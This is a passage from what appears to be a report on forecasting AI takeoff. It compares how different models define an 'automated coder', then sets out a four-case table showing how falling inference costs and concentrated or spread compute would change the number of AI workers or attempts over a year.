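Later models use different definitions of automation. One group of forecasters requires its "automated coder" to be efficient. If a very expensive system could do the work in 2031 but an efficient one came only in 2035, the group would date the automated coder to 2035. Without that requirement, the milestone would be dated to 2031, and the same events would appear as an earlier but slower takeoff. One of the forecasters thought inference scaling had produced little of the recent progress, but would expect slower growth if it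 had produced a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 model, described earlier, also takes account of running compute, through the share of research spending that goes to internal agents.

None of these models predicts how much outsiders would know about a company's progress. Capabilities can improve just as smoothly inside the company whether it publishes every result or waits a year and releases everything at once.

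### Four cases

The size and timing of a jump depend mainly on how quickly costs fall and whether owners spread their compute over many tasks or concentrate it on a few. The 2026 evidence is mixed. The Navier–Stokes effort concentrated compute heavily, while the three-hour average for the October manuscripts suggests that one very capable model can do a lot of new work at modest cost. Falling benchmark prices support the scenarios in which costs fall quickly, but the evidence for whole jobs is much weaker.

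The table uses an invented fleet that can run 1 million AI workers with ordinary inference. A new kind of work needs 100 times as much inference compute, so the fleet can support 10,000 workers or attempts at once. In the rows where the compute needed stays high, capacity grows only because the fleet does, by a factor of 2.5 in a year. Where the compute needed falls fast, that drop and the larger fleet together raise capacity 9-fold.

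| Case | First day | After a year | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay high, compute spread over many tasks | 10,000 workers do the new work, mostly for buyers who can pay a high price. Ability jumps more than volume. | 25,000 workers. Use grows gradually and people still do most of this work. | The price of a completed job stays near or above the human wage, and new models use as many tokens as old ones. |
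| Costs fall fast, compute spread over many tasks | The same 10,000 workers, so the first day is quiet. | 90,000 workers. Much of the growth may come on the day a cheaper model appears. | The cost of whole jobs, not just benchmark scores, falls at least fivefold a year, and use rises sharply after price cuts. |
| Costs stay high, compute concentrated on a few tasks | The owner can make 10,000 attempts at one problem. Ability may jump, perhaps in secret, while the volume of ordinary work falls. | 25,000 attempts. Only owners of large fleets can repeat the first result quickly. | Scores keep rising at the largest budgets, and outsiders with fewer chips cannot reproduce major results. |
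| Costs fall fast, compute concentrated on a few tasks | The same 10,000 attempts, with the same chance of a sudden result. | 90,000 attempts. The first day's effort needs only a ninth of the fleet, so many more groups can afford something similar. | Other groups repeat a major result for a small fraction of its original cost, or companies reveal that private models had reached it months earlier. |
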